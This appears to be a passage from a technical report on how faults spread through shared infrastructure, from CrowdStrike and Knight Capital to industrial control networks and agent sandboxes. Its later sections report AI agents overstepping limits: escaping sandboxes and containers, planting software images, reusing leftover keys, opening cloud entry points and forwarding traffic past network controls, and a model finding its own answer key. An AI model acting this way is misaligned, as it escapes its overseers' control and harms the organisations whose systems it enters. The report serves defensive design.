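A *staged update* limits the damage from a fault that testing misses. The supplier sends the update to a small group of machines, waits, and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, it could have stopped after about 85,000 of them. The company has since introduced stages for these updates and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Staging delays protection for the machines updated later, which matters because CrowdStrike uses these updates to respond quickly to new attacks. A short wait would probably have been enough here because the machines crashed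 so soon after the update, but a fault that takes weeks to appear can pass through every stage.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage, 19 July 2024, with the two weeks on either side. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were used directly in patient care, such as fetal monitoring or access to scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48 hours, partly because someone had to repair each computer by hand.

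Some of these disruptions would have happened anyway, but probably not many, because one of the two scanning methods detected 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day beforehand. The hospitals all used the same brand of patient record software, so the 34% may not hold for American hospitals in general. The scans also show only that a service stopped responding, not whether staff found another way to work or whether any patient was harmed.

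### AI providers as shared suppliers

A fault at an AI provider can likewise stop work at thousands of organisations that have no other connection to each other. Recovery is usually easier than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, because the provider can repair its own servers and the customers' computers keep running. An outage can still be serious for an organisation that has handed a whole job to an agent. A hospital that has used an AI assistant to make all its bookings for the past year may no longer have enough clerks to take over for a morning.

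Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes how the internet measurement company Ookla analyzed problems that American users reported on the website Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which a service had more than ten times its median number of reports. It found six such days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot combined between January and March 2025, and 51 in the same months of 2026.

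That increase probably overstates how much less reliable the services became. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days. It had almost no reports in early 2025, and Ookla compared each day with a single median for the whole period of almost 16 months. A service that gains users quickly will pass such a threshold more often even if its faults are no worse, because more people can report them. The other three services had 12 such days between them, and ChatGPT's median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

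AI providers have suppliers of their own. Ookla cites the AWS failure of 20 October 2025 as an example of a cloud fault that quickly became visible to AI users. BTW Media reported that errors affected OpenAI's programming interface, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in a single incident in July 2026. OpenAI said it was working on a fix with an infrastructure provider it did not name.

On 3 September 2026, three competing services failed on the same morning. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* give these details:

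| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Possible or stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.23 am | 9.16 am | Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which had an outage |
| Grok | About 6.30 am | 10.05 am | An outage at SpaceX's data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7.43 am | 9.15 am | A routing error, according to OpenAI |

SpaceX, whose AI business develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, so one fault may well have stopped both Claude and Grok. ChatGPT failed 80 minutes later. Some users suspected that people who could not use Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it, but nobody has confirmed this.

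Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies should use several models and plan what to do when one fails. A second model helps only if the same fault doesn't disable it too. A company that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have had neither for most of that morning. Customers therefore need to know which data centres and cloud services each provider depends on. Dai complained that the providers' unclear explanations make this risk hard to assess.

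The reserve also needs spare capacity. A provider that normally runs at 70% of capacity can take on at most 43% more traffic (30/70). If a competitor of the same size fails and half its customers switch to this provider at once, traffic rises by 50%, which is more than it can handle. For the hospital, a printed list of the day's appointments and a telephone would be a more independent reserve than a second AI model.

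### Traffic that crowds out other users

Automated traffic has burdened the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The bandwidth it used for images, videos and other multimedia files grew by 50% from January 2024 to spring 2025, according to foundation figures reported in Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*. The foundation attributes the growth largely to *crawlers*, programs that go through a site and copy its contents, in this case to train AI models.

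Crawlers are expensive because of what they read. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in *caches*, stores that can answer a request without involving the main data centre. People mostly read popular pages. A crawler requests everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and the main data centre has to supply those. In slides for a meeting of internet researchers, Wikimedia puts bots at 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. If both figures covered the same requests, a bot's request would be about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one:

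(65/35) ÷ (35/65) ≈ 3.4

They don't cover exactly the same requests, so this is only a rough comparison.

The foundation's staff, in a post republished by The Signpost (2025), say the higher everyday load leaves less room for sudden surges. One surge came on 8 May 2025, when the Catholic Church announced the election of Pope Leo XIV. Readers went to his article while editors kept updating it, and each edit made the cached copy out of date. When this happens, even a very popular page creates work for the main data centre, which is also serving the crawlers.

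A simple model of a queue shows why the remaining room matters so much. If a server can handle c requests a second and they arrive at random at an average rate of a, the average response time in seconds is:

T = 1 / (c − a)

A site that can handle 100 requests a second takes 0.02 seconds on average to respond when it receives 50 requests a second, 0.1 seconds at 90 and one second at 99. A site that seems to handle its crawler traffic well can therefore become very slow after a small increase in other traffic.

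Smaller sites have less spare capacity to absorb crawler traffic. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source projects struggling with aggressive crawlers and mentions the code-hosting platform SourceHut. Some companies have sued the crawlers' operators, but a lawsuit is hardly practical for a volunteer project.

Agents visit websites for a different reason, to fetch what they need for a particular task, and Wikimedia's figures don't separate them from crawlers. They can certainly overload a service, as OpenAI's agents did with the company's internal package store in July. They may be especially troublesome when a service is already failing, because a persistent agent tries again. If a share f of all requests fails and the agents repeat each one until it succeeds, the total load is multiplied by:

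1 / (1 − f)

The load doubles when half the requests fail and grows tenfold when 90% do. The additional requests then cause more failures.

The usual protection is a *rate limit*, which caps the number of requests a client may make in a given time. Deciding who counts as one client is difficult. If a site counts by network address, an operator with many addresses can stay under the limit on each, while a whole hospital behind a single address may exceed it. If the site counts by agent, a thousand agents making only ten requests a second each will together make 10,000. To prevent this, the site would have to count all of an operator's agents as one client, which requires the kind of identity for outside agents that NIST has left for later.

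Without waiting for such a system, operators can cap the combined requests of all their agents and make each agent pause longer after every failure. If the delay starts at one second and doubles each time, ten retries take about 17 minutes instead of a few seconds, which gives the service time to recover. The program that runs the agent should enforce the delay. The agents on government websites worked around refusals, so telling an agent in its prompt to be patient may not be enough.

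### Knight Capital and trading halts

An overloaded website slows down, which gives its staff some warning, but share-trading programs can complete millions of harmful transactions before anyone understands what is wrong. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, an American firm that carried out share orders for customers. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the firm's automatic router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, buying and selling more than 397 million shares in 154 companies.

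A router of this kind keeps track of how much of an order remains:

remaining shares = ordered shares − filled shares

An order router sends orders to the market until no part of the original order remains unfilled. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that a coding defect kept Knight's router from recognising when orders had been filled, so it went on sending them. An AI agent could similarly keep booking the same appointment if its booking tool failed to report success.

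Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and did not act on them that day. After trading began, the router kept sending orders while staff looked for the fault. On average, its orders produced almost 900,000 trades every ten minutes.

Knight Capital was left with several billion dollars in unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says brought it to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the tool was not connected to the router, so it could not stop the orders when the firm passed its own limits.

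No outsider had tampered with the router, and Knight was allowed to trade, but it lacked an automatic limit. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, lists the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally among the lessons of the case. Even a crude rule would have helped, such as stopping the router once it had bought twice as many shares as customers had ordered.

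A limit inside one firm can't prevent a crash in which every program works as designed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes while automated traders reacted to one another's sales. Prices in a central futures market began to recover after the exchange's system paused trading for a few seconds. This *trading halt* breaks the chain of reactions and gives people time to look at prices. It also blocks legitimate trades, and traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts.

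Knight's router was conventional software. Trading agents built on language models could cause a sell-off differently, because agents at many firms might run on the same model and respond to the same news in the same way. Each firm's orders could be within its own limit, so only a market-wide halt would catch them. This danger is plausible, but Knight's losses are not evidence of how likely it is.

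### Data centres that disconnect together

AI services share the electricity grid with everyone else. The danger from this comes from the power equipment in data centres rather than from a decision by an AI model. Data centres also run many services other than AI.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line in the area served by the Virginia utility Dominion. *Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reconstructs what followed. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, causing six drops in voltage within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. But many data centres had equipment that counted such drops and typically switched to backup power after three in a minute. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of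 demand disappeared from the grid almost at once, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW.

Operators traditionally plan for the sudden loss of a power station, not of this many customers. When demand disappears, the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Large rises can damage equipment or cause further disconnections, but neither reached a dangerous level that evening. The data centres stayed on backup power for hours because someone had to reconnect them by hand.

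A much larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. After another line fault in Northern Virginia, equipment at data centres with a demand of 2,970 MW switched them to backup power to protect their computers. This raised the voltage, which made equipment at a second group, with a demand of 1,099 MW, disconnect to protect its own computers. PJM and Dominion put the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two groups and almost 4% of the demand on PJM's system at the time. The operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

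A *ride-through* rule protects the grid by requiring equipment to stay connected during short, ordinary disturbances. Data centres could also use different thresholds, so that they don't all disconnect at the same moment. NERC's standards did not yet apply to data centres in July 2026, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered it to write the first standards for them by the end of the year. PJM expects these to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027. In November, NERC and PJM each submitted a proposal to the commission (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

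## How a fault in an office network reaches physical equipment

Most AI agents work on office networks, and many of these networks connect in some way to *operational technology* (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. An agent that goes wrong on an office network can leak or destroy data, but one that reaches OT could stop a water supply or injure someone.

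The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other American government bodies define OT broadly enough to include building automation and door access (*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, 2026), so the hospital's building controls are also OT.

### The Purdue model

The *Purdue model* sorts a site's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by nine agencies from seven countries, uses a version with levels 0 to 5. The last column of the table applies it to an invented example, the ventilation of the hospital's operating theatre. The ventilation keeps the air pressure in the theatre higher than in the corridor to keep germs out.

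| Level | What it contains | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move or switch something | A pressure sensor and a fan |
| 1 | Controllers, small computers that react to the sensors automatically | A controller that speeds up the fan when the pressure falls |
| 2 | Operator stations for one process | A screen where a technician sees the pressure and sets the target |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the *historian*, a database of past measurements | A server that records readings from the whole building |
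| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Email, the calendar and the scheduling assistant |

Measurements travel up through the levels and commands travel down. The lower levels can usually keep working without the higher ones. For example, if the technician's screen fails, the controller still holds the pressure at the last target. A site that follows the model strictly lets each level communicate only with the levels directly above and below it. It also puts a buffer zone between levels 3 and 4, where each side can leave data for the other without a direct connection.

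According to CISA, predictive models trained on sensor readings typically work at levels 0 to 3, for example to detect early signs of a fault. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported. Several levels should therefore separate the hospital's assistant from the fan. The staff directory server bypassed them because it was part of the office network and administered the building controls directly.

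### Controllers that obey any message

The separation between levels matters because the equipment at the bottom checks very little. According to CISA's zero trust guide, most OT networks operate without authentication, so a device cannot verify who sent a message. For example, a command in Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common, specifies the device, the operation (such as reading or writing), the place in the device's memory and the new value. The basic version has no field for a password or signature. If a controller receives a valid command to set the fan speed to zero, it does so regardless of who sent it.

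This simplifies the formula for an arrow in the reach graph. An arrow needs a network path and either a permission or a flaw. A controller without authentication in effect gives everyone permission, so only the path is left:

arrow(A, B) = path(A, B)

If a controller doesn't check who sent a message, an administrator can't cut off a sender by withdrawing a permission. The administrator has to stop the message from reaching the controller, unless somebody replaces the controller or puts a device in front of it that checks the sender.

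Newer versions of these protocols can sign messages, but many sites leave signing off because it complicates integration with older equipment. That equipment may stay in service for decades, and staff often have to wait for a maintenance shutdown to update it. As a fallback, the guide suggests a gateway that handles signatures and encryption for the old devices. The guide ranks signatures above secrecy in a plant, partly because an expired certificate need not halt operations if the messages are still readable.

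The guide warns that an ordinary network scan, which contacts many addresses to see which ones respond, may knock an old device offline. On a plant network, a search like the one Anthropic's internal research model made for its missing machine could therefore do damage before the model had broken into anything.

### Remote maintenance and the Davis-Besse worm

Suppliers often maintain industrial equipment remotely, and operators need remote access to sites such as pumping stations. CISA calls remote access a major weakness in operational technology (OT), because it opens a path from outside into a network with little protection of its own. The connection may also bypass the firewall at the network's main entry point.

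On 25 January 2003, a *worm* (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) spread from the office network to the plant network at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, and infected a server there. The worm, called Slammer, was spreading across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The power company's firewall would have blocked it, but it came in through a contractor's network that had a separate connection to the office network. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier, but plant staff had not installed it.

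Slammer only sent out copies of itself as fast as it could and contained no instructions about power stations, but its traffic overloaded the plant network. The display that shows operators the most important safety readings, such as core temperature, was unavailable for almost five hours, and the plant's process computer for about six.

The worm did not disable the equipment that shuts down or cools the reactor. Both failed systems also had analogue backups, which the worm could not affect. The reactor had been out of operation since early 2002, so the incident did not test how well the operators of a running plant would have managed with only the backups.

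Nobody aimed the worm at Davis-Besse, so the case is a better comparison for an agent's mistake than most attacks on industry. An agent that repeats a request thousands of times on a network connected to a plant could cause the same kind of overload without sending any commands to the plant's equipment.

For remote access, the zero trust guide strongly recommends a *jump host*, a closely monitored computer that is the only way in. It requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, and can record what each user does. Operators also often open a supplier's connection only for an agreed maintenance period. Neither measure would have helped at Davis-Besse unless staff had also found and closed the contractor's connection.

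### Shared accounts and data servers

If an account works on both the office and the plant network, an intruder who steals its login at the office can also log in at the plant. The zero trust guide cites Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, which steals credentials from office directory servers. Those credentials can also work at the plant if it uses the same directory, so the guide advises a completely separate directory for operational technology (OT). An AI agent that collects passwords to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents did on their way to Hugging Face, could get into a plant the same way without looking for one.

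The historian, the server that stores the plant's readings, can also connect the two networks. Office staff only need to read its figures, perhaps to plan purchases. But if the historian answers requests from the office and can also contact the controllers, anyone who takes it over through a flaw can send them commands from inside the plant. A safer arrangement puts a copy of the historian in the buffer zone. The plant sends new readings to the copy and the office reads them there, so no request from the office reaches the original.

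### Business dependence and Colonial Pipeline

An office fault can also stop a plant without reaching its equipment. On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast, found ransomware on its office computers. Ransomware encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. The criminals had got in through a remote access account that the company no longer meant to use and that required only a password.

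Colonial then shut down the pipeline itself. Its pumps, valves and control computers still worked, and investigators found no evidence that the criminals had reached them. The company said it shut the pipeline down to keep the malware from spreading to those systems. News reports said the attack had also affected billing, which would have made it hard to charge for deliveries. By the time the company began restarting the pipeline on 12 May, many filling stations had run out of fuel, partly because of panic buying.

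On a reach graph, the last arrow to Colonial's pipeline would start at the managers who decided to stop it. A better firewall between the networks could not have removed that arrow, but it might have made the decision easier. Colonial might have kept pumping if it could have shown quickly that the malware couldn't spread from the office network to the pipeline's controls, and if it had had another way to record deliveries.

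The zero trust guide recommends that each part of a plant be able to run without outside networks, and that operators decide in advance when to disconnect or shut down. An intrusion into the safety network may justify a shutdown, which limits the harm to lost money, but an intrusion into a disconnected engineering computer may not. Such plans also matter for accidents with agents. If an agent deleted a fuel company's billing records, as the PocketOS agent deleted rental bookings, deliveries could stop without the agent ever reaching the pumps.

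### What AI changes

Getting from an office computer to a controller takes a series of different steps, which used to require specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can complete these steps on a simulated network called "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

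Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, at first failed to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with control systems. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

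Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. A real plant would probably be harder to attack, because AISI's test networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them and is not penalized for setting off alarms. However, the model's results on these networks kept improving with more computation up to AISI's limit, and newer models have appeared since.

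AISI had told the model to attack, so the test measures ability, not how often an agent would enter a plant unasked. The developers' accounts of the 2026 intrusions describe agents in websites, databases and cloud servers, not in industrial equipment. Several affected companies remain unnamed, so outsiders can't fully check these accounts. The attacks on American infrastructure operators in autumn 2026 were deliberate, so they don't show what an agent might do by mistake.

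AI can also create new routes into a plant. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, according to CISA's AI guidance. A technician who replaces an old controller with one of these may connect level 1 directly to the internet. The guidance tells buyers to ask whether a device can work without the supplier's cloud and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

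An AI system with no connection to the plant can still affect it through the people who work there. If a language model generates a plausible but false reading and an operator acts on it, firewalls do not stop the error from reaching the equipment.

### The guidance of December 2025

The nine agencies organise their advice on AI in OT around four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the way the supplier developed it.
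2. Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technique would do.
3. Establish governance, so that it is clear who is responsible for the system and how staff test it before it runs on live equipment.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations.

The worked example for the second principle is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The fictional company wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. One of its limits is that collecting the data must not push the network above 80% of its capacity. Such a limit addresses the problem at Davis-Besse, where traffic alone disabled the displays.

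False alarms should also be rare, because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. The agencies advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 200 pumps every day and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of its checks, while one pump a month really begins to fail. In 30 days it makes 6,000 checks and raises about 60 false alarms, compared with one real fault. Operators can start to ignore the model as a result, even though a 1% error rate sounds low.

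The agencies prefer that a computer inside the plant send selected readings or summaries to an outside server for the AI to use, instead of letting the AI fetch data from the plant. The AI then needs no login to the plant or permanent connection into it, so a hijacked or overly persistent agent has neither to exploit. The generator system could work this way because it only has to advise people when to schedule maintenance.

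The design doesn't work for an AI system that controls equipment, because the system's commands have to travel into the plant. For these systems, the agencies want operators to limit what AI may do without a person involved. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), and that people remain responsible for physical safety.

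Human approval is a weaker protection in a plant than in an office, because physical processes continue while an operator decides. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. If a tank would overflow within ten seconds of a wrong command, nobody could read and refuse a request in time. The agencies therefore also recommend fixed limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control requires people who can still do it, and they warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill.

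The guidance is voluntary. The agencies also note that international AI standards mostly address office IT and that AI systems may not meet strict industrial safety standards. An operator who wants to follow the guidance therefore has to work out many of the thresholds alone.

### Zero trust and one-way links

*Zero trust* means that a network doesn't trust a user or device just because it is already inside. The network checks that every request is legitimate, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. The April 2026 guide says that applying these office rules wholesale to plants is neither reasonable nor feasible. An engineer who can't log in during an emergency may be unable to prevent an accident, so the guide calls for emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks. It says operators should limit how long these accounts last and monitor them closely, because an intruder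 could use them too.

The strongest separation the guide describes is the *data diode*, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A typical design has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a light detector on the office side, so readings can leave the plant but the office cannot send a signal back. A diode has no setting that opens the return direction, whereas a firewall depends on software and settings in which an agent might find a flaw, as OpenAI's agents did in the package store.

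A diode on the only link between the office and plant networks at Davis-Besse would have kept the worm out. But a diode protects only its own link, so it would not have helped if the contractor had also been connected to the plant network. People can carry malware past it on a USB stick, and the guide describes such removable media as a significant danger to isolated networks. The guide advises against buying equipment that relies on isolation alone for its security.

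A one-way link also blocks useful traffic. The sender gets no confirmation that its data has arrived, and software updates and remote repairs have to reach the plant some other way. If these workarounds are too much trouble, somebody may eventually add a second, two-way connection. A diode also can't correct wrong advice based on the data it lets out. It would not have restored Colonial's billing system, though it might have reassured the managers that the pipeline was safe to run.

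In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These commitments concern who makes the decision. Outsiders cannot verify whether the command networks are separate from other networks, because public descriptions of them are too general.

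### Independent shutdown systems

If a harmful command does get through, a *safety instrumented system* can still prevent an accident. This is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves or switches that does nothing except bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. Suppose the hospital has a steam boiler with such a system. The boiler's ordinary controller decides how much heat it needs, but fuel flows only under this condition:

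fuel flows = controller requests heat and pressure < limit

An agent that gained control of the ordinary controller could keep requesting heat, but the safety system would still close the fuel valve once the pressure reached the limit. The safety system can do this without detecting an attack or determining why the controller sent the command.

This protection depends on the control and safety systems being separate. If they share a pressure sensor and it gets stuck at a low value, both will act on the same wrong reading. If they share a network, an intruder may be able to change the safety limit. *Trisis*, malware discovered at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the safety controllers. For this reason, the zero trust guide recommends keeping the two systems on separate parts of the network.

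Even a fully independent safety system protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. If an agent turned the heating down on a winter night, the cold could harm patients, but the boiler's safety system would not react because low pressure does not endanger the boiler. A shutdown can also do harm. If the hospital uses the steam to sterilise surgical instruments, an agent that kept triggering the safety system would force surgeons to postpone operations, even though the system worked correctly each time.

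### Agents that operate machines directly

In the cases so far, the operators did not want the office software to control machinery. Anthropic, however, is developing a way for AI agents to control physical equipment. Its Model Hardware Standard (MHS), announced on 27 August 2026, is a common format for connecting agents to any device with a programmable interface, such as a microscope or a robotic arm. Fortune (2026) calls it Anthropic's first move into "physical AI". The standard also works with other companies' models.

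The central part is a *driver*, a program that translates between a computer and a device. It offers simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). The driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

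For now, MHS is a research preview for laboratories and manufacturers. Anthropic reports that scientists at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run one kind of experiment about three times faster. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. At a hypothetical ten frequency losses a day, a person would still have to step in about once every two weeks.

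The agents also misunderstood physical events. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until researchers corrected it. Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. An agent that mistakes foaming for a software fault may repeat the step that caused it, which could be much more dangerous with a reactive chemical than with a protein.

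MHS gives a language model write access to equipment, whereas the December guidance describes language models as typically working in the business levels of a plant. The two don't strictly conflict, because the guidance is for critical infrastructure and MHS has started in laboratories and factories. But MHS is meant for any programmable device, and Anthropic plans to make it open source, so operators of critical infrastructure will be able to use it.

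The limits in the driver are the main safeguard Anthropic describes, but Anthropic does not say which component enforces them. If the driver does, an agent with administrator rights on the same computer might be able to bypass it and send commands directly to the device. A limit can also be wrong from the start, since users describe their equipment in ordinary language, sometimes by answering an agent's questions. And limits on single devices don't necessarily prevent two of them from colliding. A switch that cuts power to a robot's motor when someone enters the robot's area would avoid these problems, because it works independently of the driver.

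Agents can also write a fixed program for a device instead of deciding each step as they go. Claude did this after learning to align a laser by trial and error. Engineers can read and test such a program before they rely on it, but it may issue commands faster than the agent or a person can follow, which leaves less time to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

Anthropic says MHS reduces the time to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Some of that time goes to tedious programming, but a plant also uses it to find out what could go wrong. The zero trust guide calls for engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff to review every change to OT before anyone makes it. MHS would not shorten these reviews, and a company that has connected a machine in an hour may be tempted to skip them. The reviews matter more because agents can be hijacked. In one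 case, a calendar invitation was enough to make Google's assistant switch on a boiler.

Anthropic plans to develop more safety tests with its partners and to publish its findings when it releases the standard. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027.

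## Isolating the network and the machine an agent runs on

A data diode protects a plant from whatever happens on the office network. An organisation can also isolate the computer the agent runs on. Engineers call such a closed environment a *sandbox*, and it is meant to keep whatever runs inside from affecting anything outside.

AISI's sandboxing protocol separates three problems: which tools the model may use, whether it can get into the machine its sandbox runs on (the *host*), and which other systems it can contact over the network. On the night of 9 July 2026, during the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent took control of the virtual machine hosting its sandbox. The network controls then blocked its attempt to go online, but it got out through Artifactory, a package store those controls allowed it to use.

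### From a process to a disconnected machine

How far a flaw can spread depends on what the agent's environment shares with its neighbours. From the weakest separation to the strongest, the usual options are:

| Level | What separates the agent | What it still shares | What a single flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system gives each running program its own memory | The kernel, the network connection and the user's files | The whole machine |
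| Container | The program also sees only its own set of files and processes | The kernel | Every container on the machine |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own kernel | The processor and the *hypervisor*, the program that divides up the physical machine | Every virtual machine on that computer |
| Separate hardware | A physical computer of its own | Network equipment, shared storage and remote administration | Other computers that depend on the same equipment |
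| Physical disconnection | No cable or radio link to other networks | People, and the disks on which they carry data | Any computer that later reads one of those disks |

Running an agent in its own process hardly contains it. An agent that runs under an engineer's account can usually open the engineer's files, including any that contain a key, without exploiting a vulnerability.

Containers start quickly and need little memory, which suits evaluators who run the same test thousands of times. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for its testing software, describes running the agent's commands in a separate environment, typically a container, while the program that manages the test runs outside it. The weakness of containers is that they share a kernel with the server they run on, so a kernel flaw can let an agent escape. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a recently published flaw in the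 Linux kernel to get out of one of Artifactory's containers, then took over the server and moved on to connected systems.

In a virtual machine, the same flaw would normally give the agent control of only the simulated computer's kernel. It would need another flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the neighbours. Hypervisors offer fewer functions to attack than a full kernel, but they can still have flaws, and so can the processor underneath. In 2018 researchers showed that a processor flaw called Spectre could let a program inside a virtual machine read the host's memory.

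Separate hardware removes that danger but is expensive. An evaluator who has to complete 3,000 two-hour runs within 60 hours would need 100 computers running nonstop, whereas 100 virtual machines might fit on a few large servers. The computers also still have a network connection, and administrators usually have a system for restarting or reinstalling all of them remotely. An agent that took over that system would control every computer.

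### Refusing outbound traffic by default

A list of forbidden addresses does little to stop an agent that looks for unusual routes, because nobody can list every address it might try. It is safer to block all outgoing traffic except to a few named destinations.

Even a short list of permitted sites can allow too much. The Kimi K3 model found its answer key on GitHub, which was on the list for a good reason. Sites where visitors can run their own programs are riskier, because those programs can forward traffic anywhere. In May, some of OpenAI's research runs had access to a *web cache*, a service that supplies web pages under central controls. According to OpenAI, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and then set up a small program there that forwarded their requests to other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion.

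The rules therefore have to cover both which destinations the agent can reach and what it can do there. For example, it might be allowed to download from a repository but not upload to it. An ordinary firewall can't enforce this, because most traffic is encrypted, which hides nearly everything but the address. The usual solution is a *proxy*, an intermediary that receives the agent's request, checks it and makes its own request to the destination.

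Looking up a website's name also creates outgoing traffic, which is easy to overlook. Before a program contacts a site, it sends the name to a local name server to get the site's numerical address. If the local server doesn't have the address, it forwards the request to a server controlled by the name's owner, who can read the request and choose the reply. The request and the reply are both short pieces of text, so lookups can carry messages in either direction even if the firewall blocks every ordinary connection.

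To close this route, the local name server has to answer only queries for permitted names and never forward others. A machine with two or three permitted destinations may not need a name server, since an administrator can store their addresses on the machine.

### Intermediaries as part of the boundary

If an agent can use a package store that fetches software from the internet on request, the agent is only two steps from the internet on the reach graph. An organisation that blocks direct internet access with a firewall but allows such a store is relying partly on the store's software to contain the agent, and the developers of that software may never have expected it to have to resist attacks.

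Incoming traffic can also be dangerous. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents made Artifactory store their own software image under the name of a trusted one. Any run that later requested the trusted image could have received the agents' image instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to become administrators again.

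Each additional intermediary adds another chance of a flaw that agents can find and use. If each of ten intermediaries independently had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of containing such a flaw, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. The first precaution is therefore to use few intermediaries and switch off every function they don't need. Each one also needs security updates installed promptly, an isolated machine to run on, and its own short list of permitted destinations.

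Nothing inside the isolation boundary should be able to change it. If a machine can rewrite its own firewall rules, an agent that takes over the machine can do so too. During the July events, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud account and created new entry points there, which potentially exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

### A design for an agent that only installs software

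Suppose the hospital wants an agent to analyse a year of appointment statistics. The agent writes and runs its own programs, for which it needs free statistical packages, but it needs nothing else from the internet. A suitable design could look like this:

1. On a separate computer, an administrator downloads an agreed set of packages, together with everything they depend on, and checks them. The administrator saves them as a fixed copy that every run can read but none can change.
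2. Each run gets a new virtual machine with its own empty disk and the package copy attached as a second, read-only disk. The virtual machine has no network connection. When the run ends, the hospital deletes the machine and its disk.
3. A control program outside the virtual machine exchanges text with the language model, passes the model's commands in and returns the output.
4. The control program receives a new credential for each run. It allows the program to read that run's statistics and save one result, and it expires when the run ends. The credential never enters the virtual machine.
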